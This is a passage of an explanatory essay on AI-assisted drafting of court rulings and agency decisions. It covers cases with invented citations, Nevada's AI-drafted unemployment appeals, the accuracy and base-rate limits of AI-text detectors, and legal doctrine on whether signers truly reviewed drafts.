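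On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and told the trial court's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith's majority opinion called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The panel could examine the original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed with the outcome but joined only the final paragraph of the opinion.

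The ruling doesn't settle how much the AI draft mattered. The injunction was a separate document from the restraining order, and the majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, a mistake judges can make without AI. The panel neither sanctioned him nor decided whether the law is constitutional. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues before a new judge. As of late October 2026, the plaintiffs could still ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

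So the false draft may have changed nothing in July 2025 but still harmed the plaintiffs in 2026, because it gave the appeals court a strong reason to remove a judge who had ruled for them twice.

### Judge Neals's withdrawn opinion

In the second case, investors sued CorMedix, a drug company, for allegedly misleading them. On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss the suit. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers sent him a list of errors in his opinion. As Grassley (2025) summarised it, the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, quoted passages that weren't in the cited decisions, and got the outcomes of some cases wrong.

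Neals withdrew the opinion and later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Like Wingate, he said the opinion was a draft that had gone out before the usual review, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

The judge's chambers already prohibited generative AI for research and drafting, but he had only told staff the rule verbally. He has since put it in writing. A written rule is easier to enforce, but it would not have helped a judge who didn't know someone had broken it. Checking the quotations would have caught the errors whatever their source.

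Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again declined to dismiss the suit, this time without the intern's research. As in Mississippi, the errors were in the supporting material, and correcting them did not change the judge's conclusion. This fits the research on clerks, which suggested that drafters influence the reasons and facts in an opinion more than who wins. But the same judge ruled both times in each case, and two cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

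Interns and clerks also complicate the comparison between AI and human drafters. In both chambers, a human assistant took material from an AI system and passed it to the judge. Each judge may have trusted the draft because of what he knew about the assistant, without knowing that some of it came from an AI system with quite different weaknesses.

### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

Government agencies make many more decisions than federal judges do, and have more to gain from faster drafting. In Nevada, a worker who loses a claim for unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and issues a written decision. The state began working with Google in September 2023 on a tool to draft those decisions. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the AI compares a transcript of the referee's video hearing with relevant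 cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision for a referee to verify.

Under the old process, reviewing the hearing and writing the decision took an average of three hours. The agency's director said in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* that the AI can produce a ruling within five minutes. An agency spokesperson later told the outlet that human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. At that rate, a referee could approve 6 to 18 decisions in the three hours that one used to take.

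Whether 10 to 30 minutes is enough depends on what the referee already knows. A referee who held the hearing that week will remember the evidence and may quickly notice if a draft gets it wrong. One who wasn't there, or who has heard forty similar cases since, needs the transcript. An hour of speech is roughly 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read, even before looking up the law. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* argued that the state would save the time it wanted only if the review was "very cursory". That goes a little too far, because a draft saves the time it takes to type up a correct decision. But the three hours also included going back over the hearing, which a referee who spends ten minutes on a draft mostly skips.

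A missed error may also be hard to undo. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out that a Nevada court reviewing the decision can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the referee adopts the AI's reading of a disputed resignation, the court will treat that reading as the referee's own finding. The article also warns that AI models give wrong or misleading answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. That range matches the results of a 2024 Stanford study of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters legal research tools, so it is a poor guide to how often Google's tool misjudges a benefits claim.

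The state had wanted to start using the tool in 2024, but disappointing accuracy delayed it. By March 2026 the agency was rolling it out at a total cost of $2.6 million, according to AP (2026). The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece, objects that claimants can't opt out and may not know that AI wrote the ruling. The delay is mildly reassuring because it suggests that someone was measuring accuracy, but better accuracy won't keep referees alert. As state senator Skip Daly put it, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." In Aghion and Tirole's model, a sensible signer also gets comfortable as the drafts improve. As in the pathology trial, the most useful figure would be how often referees reject wrong recommendations.

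### The failures that nobody sees

The Mississippi and New Jersey errors became public because they were easy to prove. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a cited case exists. If a draft instead leaves out a witness's best testimony or describes a close legal question as settled, the losing party has no such clear error to point to.

Suppose judges sign 1,000 AI-drafted orders. Twenty cite a case that doesn't exist, and another 20 omit evidence that should have changed the result. If the losing lawyers look up the citations in three-quarters of cases, they will expose 15 of the invented citations. They may well object to the omissions too, but losing sides routinely complain about how the judge treated the evidence, so nobody will record their appeals as AI failures. The public will hear about 15 invented citations and no omissions, although the omissions were just as common and did more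 damage.

If the courts then switch to tools that cite only real cases, known failures will fall to zero, but the 20 omissions will remain. Judges might check less because the embarrassing mistakes have stopped.

Whether an error is caught also depends on who is on the other side. Mississippi's attorney general was defending a state law, and CorMedix had a large law firm, so both had good reason to read the rulings closely and the staff to do it. One judge in Jaitley and colleagues' survey, with a caseload of 3,500 to 5,500, said they were unlikely to discover invented cases in lawyers' filings unless the opposing lawyers spotted them. A Nevada claimant without a lawyer may never look up a citation. In the Los Angeles debt cases, where the defendants hadn't responded, the court granted even the defective requests in Worledge and colleagues' sample.

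Known failures can also make review seem less reliable than it is. They don't show how many AI drafts judges reviewed properly, or how many invented cases clerks removed before anyone outside chambers saw them. Nobody knows the total number of AI drafts, so the failure rate is unknown. Two bad rulings out of 200 drafts would be a serious problem, but two out of 20,000 would compare well with most human work.

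Suspicion isn't a reliable substitute for this information. JetStream's *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* (2026), an editorial on a company website, complains that an appeals judge hinted in a published opinion that Rodriguez had misused AI in an election case, and that the article the appeals judge cited didn't support the charge. If the editorial is right, a judge who was open about using AI came under suspicion for it, which gives other judges a reason not to disclose their own use.

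An invented citation in a ruling reliably shows that nobody checked it before the judge issued the ruling. If Perplexity had happened to get every party and quotation right, Wingate's chambers could have skipped the same review, and the order would have looked like any other.

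## Can AI drafting be detected in a signed document?

Mississippi's lawyers found the errors in Judge Wingate's order, including invented plaintiffs, by comparing it with the case file. An accurate AI draft has no such errors, so anyone checking whether AI wrote it has to look at the wording. An *AI detector* is software that estimates from the wording whether an AI model wrote a text. The best detectors are now very accurate on ordinary prose, but legal documents are harder to classify. Some methods can test a single document, while others can only estimate how many documents in a large collection involved AI.

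### Testing one document

Most commercial detectors are classifiers trained on human-written and AI-written texts to tell the two apart, much as Avraham and colleagues trained a model to tell justices apart. The developer doesn't have to specify what the model should look for, but may then be unable to explain why a text got its score.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags as AI-written, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts it misses. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured both rates for three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and one open-source detector (RoBERTa). Both rates were close to zero for Pangram, and its performance largely held up on passages of under 50 words and on text reworded by "humanizer" tools to avoid detection. Pangram was also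 the only one of the four that could keep false positives to 1 in 200 without missing much AI text.

Another method measures how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. An actual word with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/16 carries 4 bits. AI models tend to produce likely words, so their text usually averages fewer bits per word than human text does.

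Legal writing is a problem for this method because lawyers' wording is predictable too. After "by a preponderance of the", the next word is almost certainly "evidence", whoever is writing. *DivScore* (2025) tries to solve this by comparing a general language model with one adapted to the specialist field. It describes four difficult cases that two established predictability detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, both missed. In one, GPT-4o continued a hospital discharge summary from its first third. The two models disagreed more about GPT-4o's text (4.22 on the paper's measure) than about the human text (2.73). But the researchers chose these cases for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often the older detectors fail on legal or medical documents.

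A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI supplier adds to its model's text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, with a new division for each word, and the model slightly favours green words. A person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green words in a 200-word passage, and rarely more than 115. If the passage has 140, AI almost certainly wrote it. Only someone with the key can check for the watermark, and heavy rewriting removes it. A missing watermark proves little, since the drafter could have used a model without one.

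Finally, a researcher could compare a document with the signer's earlier writing, for example using a judge's opinions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a baseline. The function-word studies of clerks suggest this would be unreliable, because Bodwin and colleagues could barely distinguish clerks' drafts from Judge Easterbrook's own opinions. A judge's style may also change when new clerks arrive, and an AI model can imitate the judge's old opinions.

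### Counting words across many documents

AI models overuse certain words, and researchers can estimate AI use from how much more common those words have become. Suppose "underscores" appeared in 4 percent of a court's opinions every year until 2022 and in 10 percent in 2026. If nothing else changed, AI probably helped write at least 6 percent of the 2026 opinions. This method can't identify which opinions those are, because 4 of every 10 opinions with the word would have contained it anyway. It can also overestimate AI use if judges pick up the word from reading AI text.

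*The New Pro Se* (2026) applies a version of this method to people who represent themselves in US federal civil cases. It combines words typical of AI with two other signs, unusually even sentence lengths and a varied vocabulary. The study set a threshold using complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from before AI tools were available, then measured how much more often later complaints crossed it. The net increase was 9.8 percent overall and 13.9 percent for complaints not on standard forms. The larger increase makes sense because forms leave less room for prose. The measure is a proxy for visible signs of AI drafting and isn't meant to prove that any one person used AI.

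### How often is a flag right?

Suppose a court issues 1,000 opinions, and AI drafted 50 of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of AI drafts flags 45 of the 50. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags an average of 9.5 of the 950 human-written opinions, so 83 percent of its flags (45 of 54.5) are correct. If the false positive rate is 5 percent, it flags an average of 47.5 human-written opinions, and only 49 percent of its flags are correct.

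The answer also depends on how common AI drafting is. The table shows how often a flag is right if the detector catches 90 percent of AI drafts.

| Share of opinions that AI drafted | 0.5% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 48% | 15% |
| 5% | 90% | 83% | 49% |
| 20% | 98% | 96% | 82% |

Few of the federal judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' survey reported drafting rulings with AI. If about 1 percent of opinions are actually drafted with AI, a flag from a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate is wrong slightly more often than it's right.

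Testing many opinions by the same judge raises the risk of a false accusation. If a detector has a 1 percent false positive rate and its errors are independent, a judge who writes 80 opinions without AI has a 55 percent chance of at least one false flag. The errors may not be independent, because the detector could repeatedly flag a judge whose natural style resembles AI text. Ten flags for one judge therefore may not be ten separate pieces of evidence.

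A flagged writer may also find it hard to respond. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports on writers who say that editors' detection tools wrongly flagged their work and who don't know what triggered the result. A judge whose opinion was flagged could at least produce notes and earlier drafts.

### Correcting a count for both errors

A detector can give a good estimate for a whole collection even if its individual flags are unreliable. Let p be the true share of AI-drafted documents, s the share of AI drafts that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. The share it flags, q, is made up of correct and false flags:

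q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Rearranging this gives the true share:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example with a 5 percent false positive rate, the detector flags 92.5 opinions out of 1,000. The formula gives (0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, the correct share of AI-drafted opinions, although about half the flags are wrong. But we need to know the detection rate (s) and the false positive rate (f) for the kind of document being tested, and f is much easier to find.

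In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) drew a random sample of 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, removed the courts' automatic headers, and ran the remaining text through Pangram. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram gave any probability above zero that it contained AI-generated text, so a hit didn't have to be mostly AI-written.

Pangram flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It flagged 1.0 percent of those from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18.0 percent from early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 24 percent from sampling error alone, but the rise is far too large to be chance.

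The older complaints are a good test for false positives because almost nobody could have used AI to write them. Pangram flagged one of the 800, a rate of 0.1 percent, but given sampling error the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.7 percent. We can't use those complaints to measure how many AI drafts Pangram misses. Shah and Levy cite a false negative rate between 0.5 and 3.8 percent from Jabarian and Imas's work. With those rates, the corrected share for 2026 is between 18.0 and 18.6 percent. If Pangram catches only 60 percent of AI-drafted complaints, the corrected share is 30 percent.

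Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors disproportionately flag non-native English speakers, which could affect many self-represented litigants. Shah and Levy's low false positive rate only partly answers this objection, because their documents came from an archive that mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute to. Self-represented people are underrepresented in it, and the false positive rate for them could be higher.

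Georgetown Law also cites a study in which paraphrasing cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, an early predictability detector, from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. Jabarian and Imas, however, found that Pangram performed well on disguised text. The objection that detectors do worse on documents mixing human and AI writing is harder to answer, because most signed documents that involve AI are probably mixed.

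### Calibrating on invented citations

To measure how many AI drafts a detector catches, researchers need legal documents they know AI helped write. A group at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its RegLab found a way to get them. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* summarises the group's November 2026 paper, *Detection Objection*.

The researchers started with a database, maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin since April 2025, of cases in which judges had criticised people for citing fictitious authorities. Someone who files a brief full of nonexistent cases has almost certainly used AI. The researchers combined filings from these cases with controls to create PhantomDocket, a benchmark for testing AI detectors on court documents. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) puts the number of filings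 with fake citations at nearly 1,000.

Pangram and another detector, EditLens, either failed to detect the AI text automatically or needed extensive tuning. Stanford HAI points to law's narrow vocabulary and repeated boilerplate, which give detectors fewer cues, and notes that commercial detectors may have had no legal writing in their training data. The near-zero error rates on general prose are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on court filings. The result also suggests that Shah and Levy's 18 percent figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

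The researchers then developed ScoreMix, which uses detector scores to estimate how common AI drafting is. It reports the share of filings that resemble those with hallucinated citations more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT. In a simplified example, a detector's average score is 0.1 for pre-ChatGPT complaints, 0.7 for filings with hallucinated citations, and 0.3 for this year's complaints. This year's average is a third of the way from 0.1 to 0.7, which suggests that about a third of the new complaints are AI-drafted. The calculation is the same as the earlier correction, with average scores in place of flags.

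In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that San Francisco's share also exceeded a third and that both figures exclude debt collection cases. According to Focal News, the share among self-represented people in Santa Clara rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026. About a third of the complaints lawyers filed there also showed signs of AI.

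The lawyers' figure is more relevant to delegated drafting, because a lawyer signs a complaint as a professional and is responsible for it. But the high share among self-represented people also matters, because a detector's flags are more reliable when AI drafting is common. If AI drafts 72 percent of a group's complaints, and a detector catches 90 percent of those with a 5 percent false positive rate, 98 percent of the flagged complaints are AI-drafted. If the same detector were used in a court where AI drafts 1 percent of opinions, 15 percent of the flagged opinions would be AI-drafted.

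The researchers also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Both extremes could be consistent with the same amount of AI drafting. If 35 percent of the complaints were AI-drafted, a strict setting that caught 29 percent of the AI drafts and flagged no human-written complaints would flag 10 percent of all complaints. A loose setting that caught every AI draft but also flagged 97 percent of human-written complaints would flag 98 percent.

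In principle, the correction formula recovers the 35 percent from either setting, but the loose setting is nearly useless in practice because s and f are so close together that a small error in f changes the result greatly. If a researcher measures 98 percent flagged and believes that f is 97 percent, the formula gives an AI share of 33 percent. If f is really 96 percent, the share is 50 percent. Readers can therefore learn very little from a detector's raw percentage without error rates for similar documents.

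PhantomDocket also has a weakness, because people who file invented citations are presumably careless and may leave more AI text unedited than a careful lawyer would. ScoreMix could therefore miss some edited AI drafts, which fits Stanford HAI's description of the estimates as conservative. The estimates could instead be too high if lawyers who don't use AI have started to write more like it since 2022, a change that complaints from before ChatGPT wouldn't show.

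Shah and Levy's 18 percent and Stanford's estimate of over a third don't necessarily conflict. Shah and Levy studied federal courts in early 2026, using a sample with too few self-represented people, and applied Pangram without tuning it on known AI filings. Stanford's figure comes from a county in Silicon Valley and excludes debt cases, in which a few companies file large numbers of near-identical complaints. Shah and Levy expected more AI use in state courts, where filing is cheaper and the rules are simpler.

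### From complaints to judges' opinions

*The New Pro Se*, *Detection Objection*, and Shah and Levy's study all measured complaints, which come from litigants and their lawyers. The same methods could work on judges' opinions, and courts published enough of them before 2022 to measure the false positive rate for each judge.

It is again hard to estimate what share of AI drafts a detector would catch. Judges rarely admit to publishing an AI draft, so researchers have no collection of opinions comparable to the thousand filings with invented citations. Wingate's first restraining order could be used to test a detector. Neals's withdrawn opinion is a doubtful example, because his intern used ChatGPT for research and someone else may have written the prose. Researchers could ask a model to draft opinions from old case files, but a clerk and a judge wouldn't have edited those drafts.

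Suppose a detector flags 3 percent of a court's 2026 opinions and has a false positive rate of 1 percent. If it catches 90 percent of AI-drafted opinions, about 2 percent of the court's opinions are AI-drafted. If it catches only 30 percent because the drafts were edited, the figure is about 7 percent. If the false positive rate has risen to 3 percent because judges' own style has changed, the figure could be zero. Researchers would need much more precise estimates of these rates before they could use a study of opinions to check whether judges' survey answers are accurate.

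### Editing, quotations and fear of detection

Few professionals who use AI sign documents written entirely by it. *LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (2024) tested detectors on text that mixed human and AI writing. The detectors showed no strong tendency to classify this text as either human or AI. They did especially badly when AI had only polished a person's words or sentences. Training detectors on mixed text helped them recognise it, but made them slightly less accurate on pure AI text.

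This makes detectors poorly suited to judging delegated drafting. A judge who rewrites every sentence of an AI draft but keeps its reasoning and selection of facts may get a lower score than one who writes a ruling alone and then asks an AI system to improve the grammar. The training for Pakistani judges in Mehmood and colleagues' trial encouraged this kind of polishing, so their opinions could look more AI-written than the judges' real influence over them would suggest.

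Light editing probably does little to hide AI drafting. The oncologists in Chen and colleagues' experiment barely shortened GPT-4's replies, so most of the AI's wording probably remained. Detectors may therefore be best at finding the drafts that signers changed least.

Quoting a human-written passage from a statute or an earlier case can lower the AI-detection score of an opinion in which AI wrote all the connecting text. The effect of standard legal phrases depends on the detector. They can make human writing look like AI to a detector that measures how predictable the text is, while a trained classifier may learn to ignore them and have only a few original sentences left to assess.

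Signers might also write differently if they expect someone to run a detector. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help, and warned roughly half of them that a detector would scan the result. The warning made little difference. On a scale where 1 means the writer submitted a chatbot message word for word, the warned writers averaged 0.95 and the others 0.98.

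Tabach then showed pairs of these pieces to 251 readers and asked which one a human had written. The readers chose the warned writer's piece 54 percent of the time. The statistical test treats all 1,999 comparisons as independent, but they involved only 41 pieces, so one or two that sounded unusually human could explain the result.

The writers also had nothing to lose, whereas a judge who fears public embarrassment has a much stronger reason to hide AI use or avoid it. Tabach cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21 percent to 2 percent after their school introduced detection software and penalties. A similar fall in flagged opinions would be hard to interpret, because judges could have stopped using AI drafts or become better at disguising them. KQED reports that the Stanford researchers expect detection to get harder anyway, as developers train models to imitate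 human style.

### Detector scores in court

Lawyers have begun to use detector scores against each other. *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (Koebler, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a jury convicted a man on two of three charges connected with illegal voting. Government lawyers ran several of the defence's filings through Pangram and submitted the results as exhibits. They complained of "defense by ChatGPT" and argued that they shouldn't have to respond to the substance of motions that were partly AI-generated.

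The defence had already disclosed in some of the filings that AI had helped prepare portions of them, as the court's rules require. The government therefore wanted Pangram to show how much the lawyers had used AI, rather than whether they had. Measuring the amount is harder for a detector because the filings mixed human and AI writing.

Pangram's results were also mixed, with only part of the text in the filings classified as AI-written. The government replied that most of the human-written text was quotation from evidence, records and earlier cases. It is reasonable to exclude quotations from the calculation. If Pangram attributes 60 percent of a brief to AI and quotations make up another 35 percent, AI wrote 60 of the remaining 65 percent, or about 92 percent of what the lawyers were responsible for composing. But this calculation works only if Pangram classifies individual passages accurately,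 so the court would need its error rate for passages from legal briefs.

Judge Mark Pittman criticised the defence lawyers for filings that were "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless" and clearly AI-generated. He noted that the defendant had three lawyers with decades of practice between them. A judge can recognise a meritless argument by reading it, without a detector. Two of the lawyers told Koebler that the story was more complicated and that they had felt they had to use AI, partly because of a health emergency.

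The government's argument also treats AI use as a reason not to answer a motion, which seems wrong. If an AI system finds a real defect in a prosecution, the defendant is entitled to a response whoever wrote the brief. Lawyers may become less willing to disclose AI use if their opponents use the disclosure against them, and courts would then have to rely more on detectors, which are less reliable than an honest statement.

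### Writing and review

Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote the text. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of filings that have real citations and confident language, but in which no lawyer seems to have engaged with the record. A detector might flag these filings, but it would also flag one that a lawyer had checked line by line and decided not to change. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who didn't work on *Detection Objection*, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality".

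Human drafting doesn't prove that the signer reviewed the document either. Harris County judges signed prosecutors' findings word for word. Those findings predate ChatGPT, so a perfect detector would correctly classify them as human-written. We would need evidence about the review itself to learn whether a signer reviewed a draft, such as a log of edits or an audit that compares signed documents with the underlying files.

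Suppose one judge reads the whole record, decides the case, has an AI system write the opinion, checks every factual statement and citation, and signs it unchanged. Another judge signs a clerk's draft without opening the file. An accurate AI detector would flag only the first opinion, even though only the first judge reviewed anything.

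## What do courts and professional rules accept as real review?

Long before AI, courts had to distinguish signers who had reviewed a draft from those who had merely approved it. They usually look at something easier to establish than the quality of the review, such as whether the signer saw the evidence or how long the review took.

### Who has to read the evidence?

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order cutting the fees agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner had taken the testimony, and an acting secretary had heard the lawyers' arguments. The agents sued, alleging that the Secretary himself had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew only what his staff had told him.

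In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Secretary of Agriculture's rate order was void if, as alleged, the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence, because "the one who decides must hear." Hughes allowed examiners to take evidence and subordinates to sift and analyse it, but the person making the decision had to "consider and appraise" it. The order recited "careful consideration of the entire record". Hughes wouldn't accept that as proof, since an official could then satisfy the law just by claiming to have considered the evidence.

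Hughes's reasoning applies to most delegated drafting. Courts accept an official's findings of fact without redoing them because they assume the official weighed the evidence. If the official didn't, courts have no reason to defer. Hughes added that the case might have been different if the acting secretary, who had heard the arguments, had also made the order. Instead, the secretary made it without having heard them.

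When the case came back to the Court in 1938, the Secretary had testified that he had read parts of the testimony to get the gist and had conferred privately with the staff who wrote the findings. According to the summary on the legal site Justia, the Court held the order void because he hadn't given the agents the "full hearing" the law required. The main problem was that the agents had never had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's claims. The Court didn't say how much of the testimony he should have read.

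The Secretary issued a new order in 1939, and the agents' lawyers questioned him in court about how he had studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages plus exhibits. They also asked why he had disregarded a memo from one of his own officials. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination." He argued that questioning a judge that way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that officials deserved the same protection.

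The 1936 ruling makes nominal sign-off unlawful in this kind of proceeding, but the 1941 ruling keeps litigants from getting the best evidence of it. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed litigants to question an official about formal findings only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A litigant who only suspects that nobody read the file will struggle to make that showing without first questioning the official.

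The government made a good argument for the protection in 1936, when it warned that agencies would be paralysed if every losing party could cross-examine the official who signed. But without that questioning, a court has to infer from the document whether the official reviewed the case, and the document often leaves this unclear. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting in 1941, pointed out that the department had carried the old rates into the reopened case along with nearly every cost figure, "even to the fourth decimal place". He thought this showed that the Secretary had ignored changes in conditions between 1933 and 1937, the period the new rates covered. Frankfurter concluded from the same findings that the Secretary had considered those changes and found them unimportant.

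Litigants can sometimes prove that a sign-off was nominal when the signer delegated a visible act, such as voting. *Decision-Making Responsibility* (1974), a law review note, describes a case in which members of the National Labor Relations Board had given staff assistants general permission to vote on their behalf. The assistants voted unanimously not to review a ruling, and there was no evidence that the members normally checked such votes. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the Board's decision. If the members had instead signed their assistants' recommendations unread, they would have reviewed the case no more closely, but the company challenging the decision would have had much less evidence.

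### When a copied ruling stands

A ruling that a judge copied from one party's papers is easier to examine, because anyone can compare the two documents. The leading American case is *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), which began when a North Carolina city hired a 24-year-old man as recreation director over a 39-year-old schoolteacher. According to the ruling, reproduced on FindLaw, the judge issued a short memorandum after a two-day trial, saying that the teacher had won and why. He asked her lawyer to write detailed findings that expanded on it, let the city object at length, and then issued his own findings.

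The appeals court thought this procedure justified a closer look at the findings, and reversed them. The Supreme Court disagreed. According to the text in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on judicial copying, the Court criticised judges who adopt the winner's findings word for word. But it said that even those findings "are those of the court", and that an appeals court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous. To reverse, the appeals judges must be firmly convinced, after looking at all the evidence, that the trial judge made a mistake.

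The Court also saw no reason to doubt that these findings were "the judge's own considered conclusions". The judge had set the framework before the lawyer drafted anything, the other side had responded, and the final version differed considerably from the lawyer's.

Under the clearly erroneous standard, appeals courts correct plain mistakes but leave the drafter wide discretion on close questions. In *Anderson*, the trial court thought the job called for broad experience, which favoured the teacher, while the appeals court thought it was mainly about athletics, which favoured the man. The Supreme Court found both readings plausible, so the trial court's reading stood. The judge had chosen that reading before the lawyer wrote the findings, but the drafter's choice gets the same protection if a judge with no view signs a draft that contains one of two plausible readings.

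Other American courts have been less forgiving, and LLRX collects many of their rulings. In *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), Maine's highest court set aside findings that the winning side's lawyer had drafted without any indication of the judge's reasons. The evidence was long and conflicting, and the court thought the lawyer's account of it was very unlikely to have matched the judge's. According to CounselStack's *Cormier v. Carty*, Massachusetts judges look harder at findings that lack a "badge of personal analysis", though copying alone doesn't invalidate findings.

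In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), a trial judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including its typing errors and its references to numbered "Facts" that didn't appear in the ruling. The winner pointed to 94 places where the judge had made changes. The appeals court accepted that he must have read the brief, but the changes were weak evidence that he had done more than that, and the court still found his findings inadequate.

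Some courts are stricter about copied opinions than about copied findings. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to accept an opinion that was essentially the winning side's proposed text. It said opinions explain why a judge reached a decision and show the litigants that the judge "actively wrestled" with their arguments. On this view, the judge must do some of the reasoning, even if the result is right.

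Canada's Supreme Court took a more relaxed view of copying in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), in which a mother and her son sued over injuries from his birth. After a 30-day trial, the judge found the hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable and awarded $4 million, according to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013). Of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment, 321 (87 percent) came almost word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions, without attribution. The Supreme Court counted only 47 that were mainly in the judge's words, as quoted in BC Injury Law's *The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying*.

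British Columbia's appeal court ordered a new trial because it wasn't satisfied that the judge had considered the case independently. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Its test is whether the copying would lead a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, to conclude that the judge hadn't put his or her mind to the issues and decided them impartially and independently. Courts presume that judges act with integrity, and the person challenging the ruling has to overcome that presumption. The Court decided that this judge's reasons showed he had addressed the issues.

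The Court then found serious errors in the judgment. vLex's *Cojocaru v. Women's* reports that the Court upheld liability against one doctor and dismissed the claims against the other two doctors, the nurse and the hospital. The judge had therefore passed the test for real review but was wrong about four of the five defendants. He might have made the same mistakes in his own words, so this doesn't prove that the copying caused them. But it does show that passing the test is weak evidence that a review would catch a wrong draft.

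These rulings apply only partly to AI. One objection to copying is that the drafter represents a party, which isn't normally true of an AI system the court supplies. The objection in *Bright* applies more directly, because a judge who signs an unexamined AI opinion hasn't wrestled with the arguments either. Lawyers could count the 321 paragraphs because the plaintiffs' submissions were on file, but an AI draft, like a clerk's, normally stays in chambers, so they would lack that proof.

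### Four seconds per lawsuit

Lawyers who collect debts have much less protection from questions about their work. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) bans false and misleading statements to consumers, including false claims that a communication comes from a lawyer. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a collection agency mailed form letters with a lawyer's mechanically reproduced signature. He had approved the form but hadn't looked at the individual debtors' files. The federal appeals court in New York held that the letters were misleading, because a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about the particular case.

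This became known as the requirement of "meaningful attorney involvement". The rule concerns what the signature implies, so a sender can sometimes avoid it by disclosing the lack of review. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), the same appeals court accepted a law firm's letter that plainly told the debtor no lawyer had yet reviewed the account.

In a lawsuit, court rules make a lawyer's signature a certificate that someone made a reasonable inquiry. In the best-known case, *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler*, Midland Funding, a company that buys unpaid debts, hired the Pressler firm to sue Daniel Bock over a credit card. The firm did not contest that a non-lawyer prepared the complaint and a lawyer opened it for four seconds, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Four Second Scan of a Collection Lawsuit Is Not Meaningful Attorney Review* (2014). Banking Finance Law Daily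 (2015) reports that the firm's computer records showed the lawyer had reviewed 672 complaints that day, which would take about 45 minutes at four seconds each.

The New Jersey federal court did not object to the automation. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (available on Justia), the judge wrote that the Act "does not mandate drudgery". He acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree about how much review was enough, but wrote that "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it."

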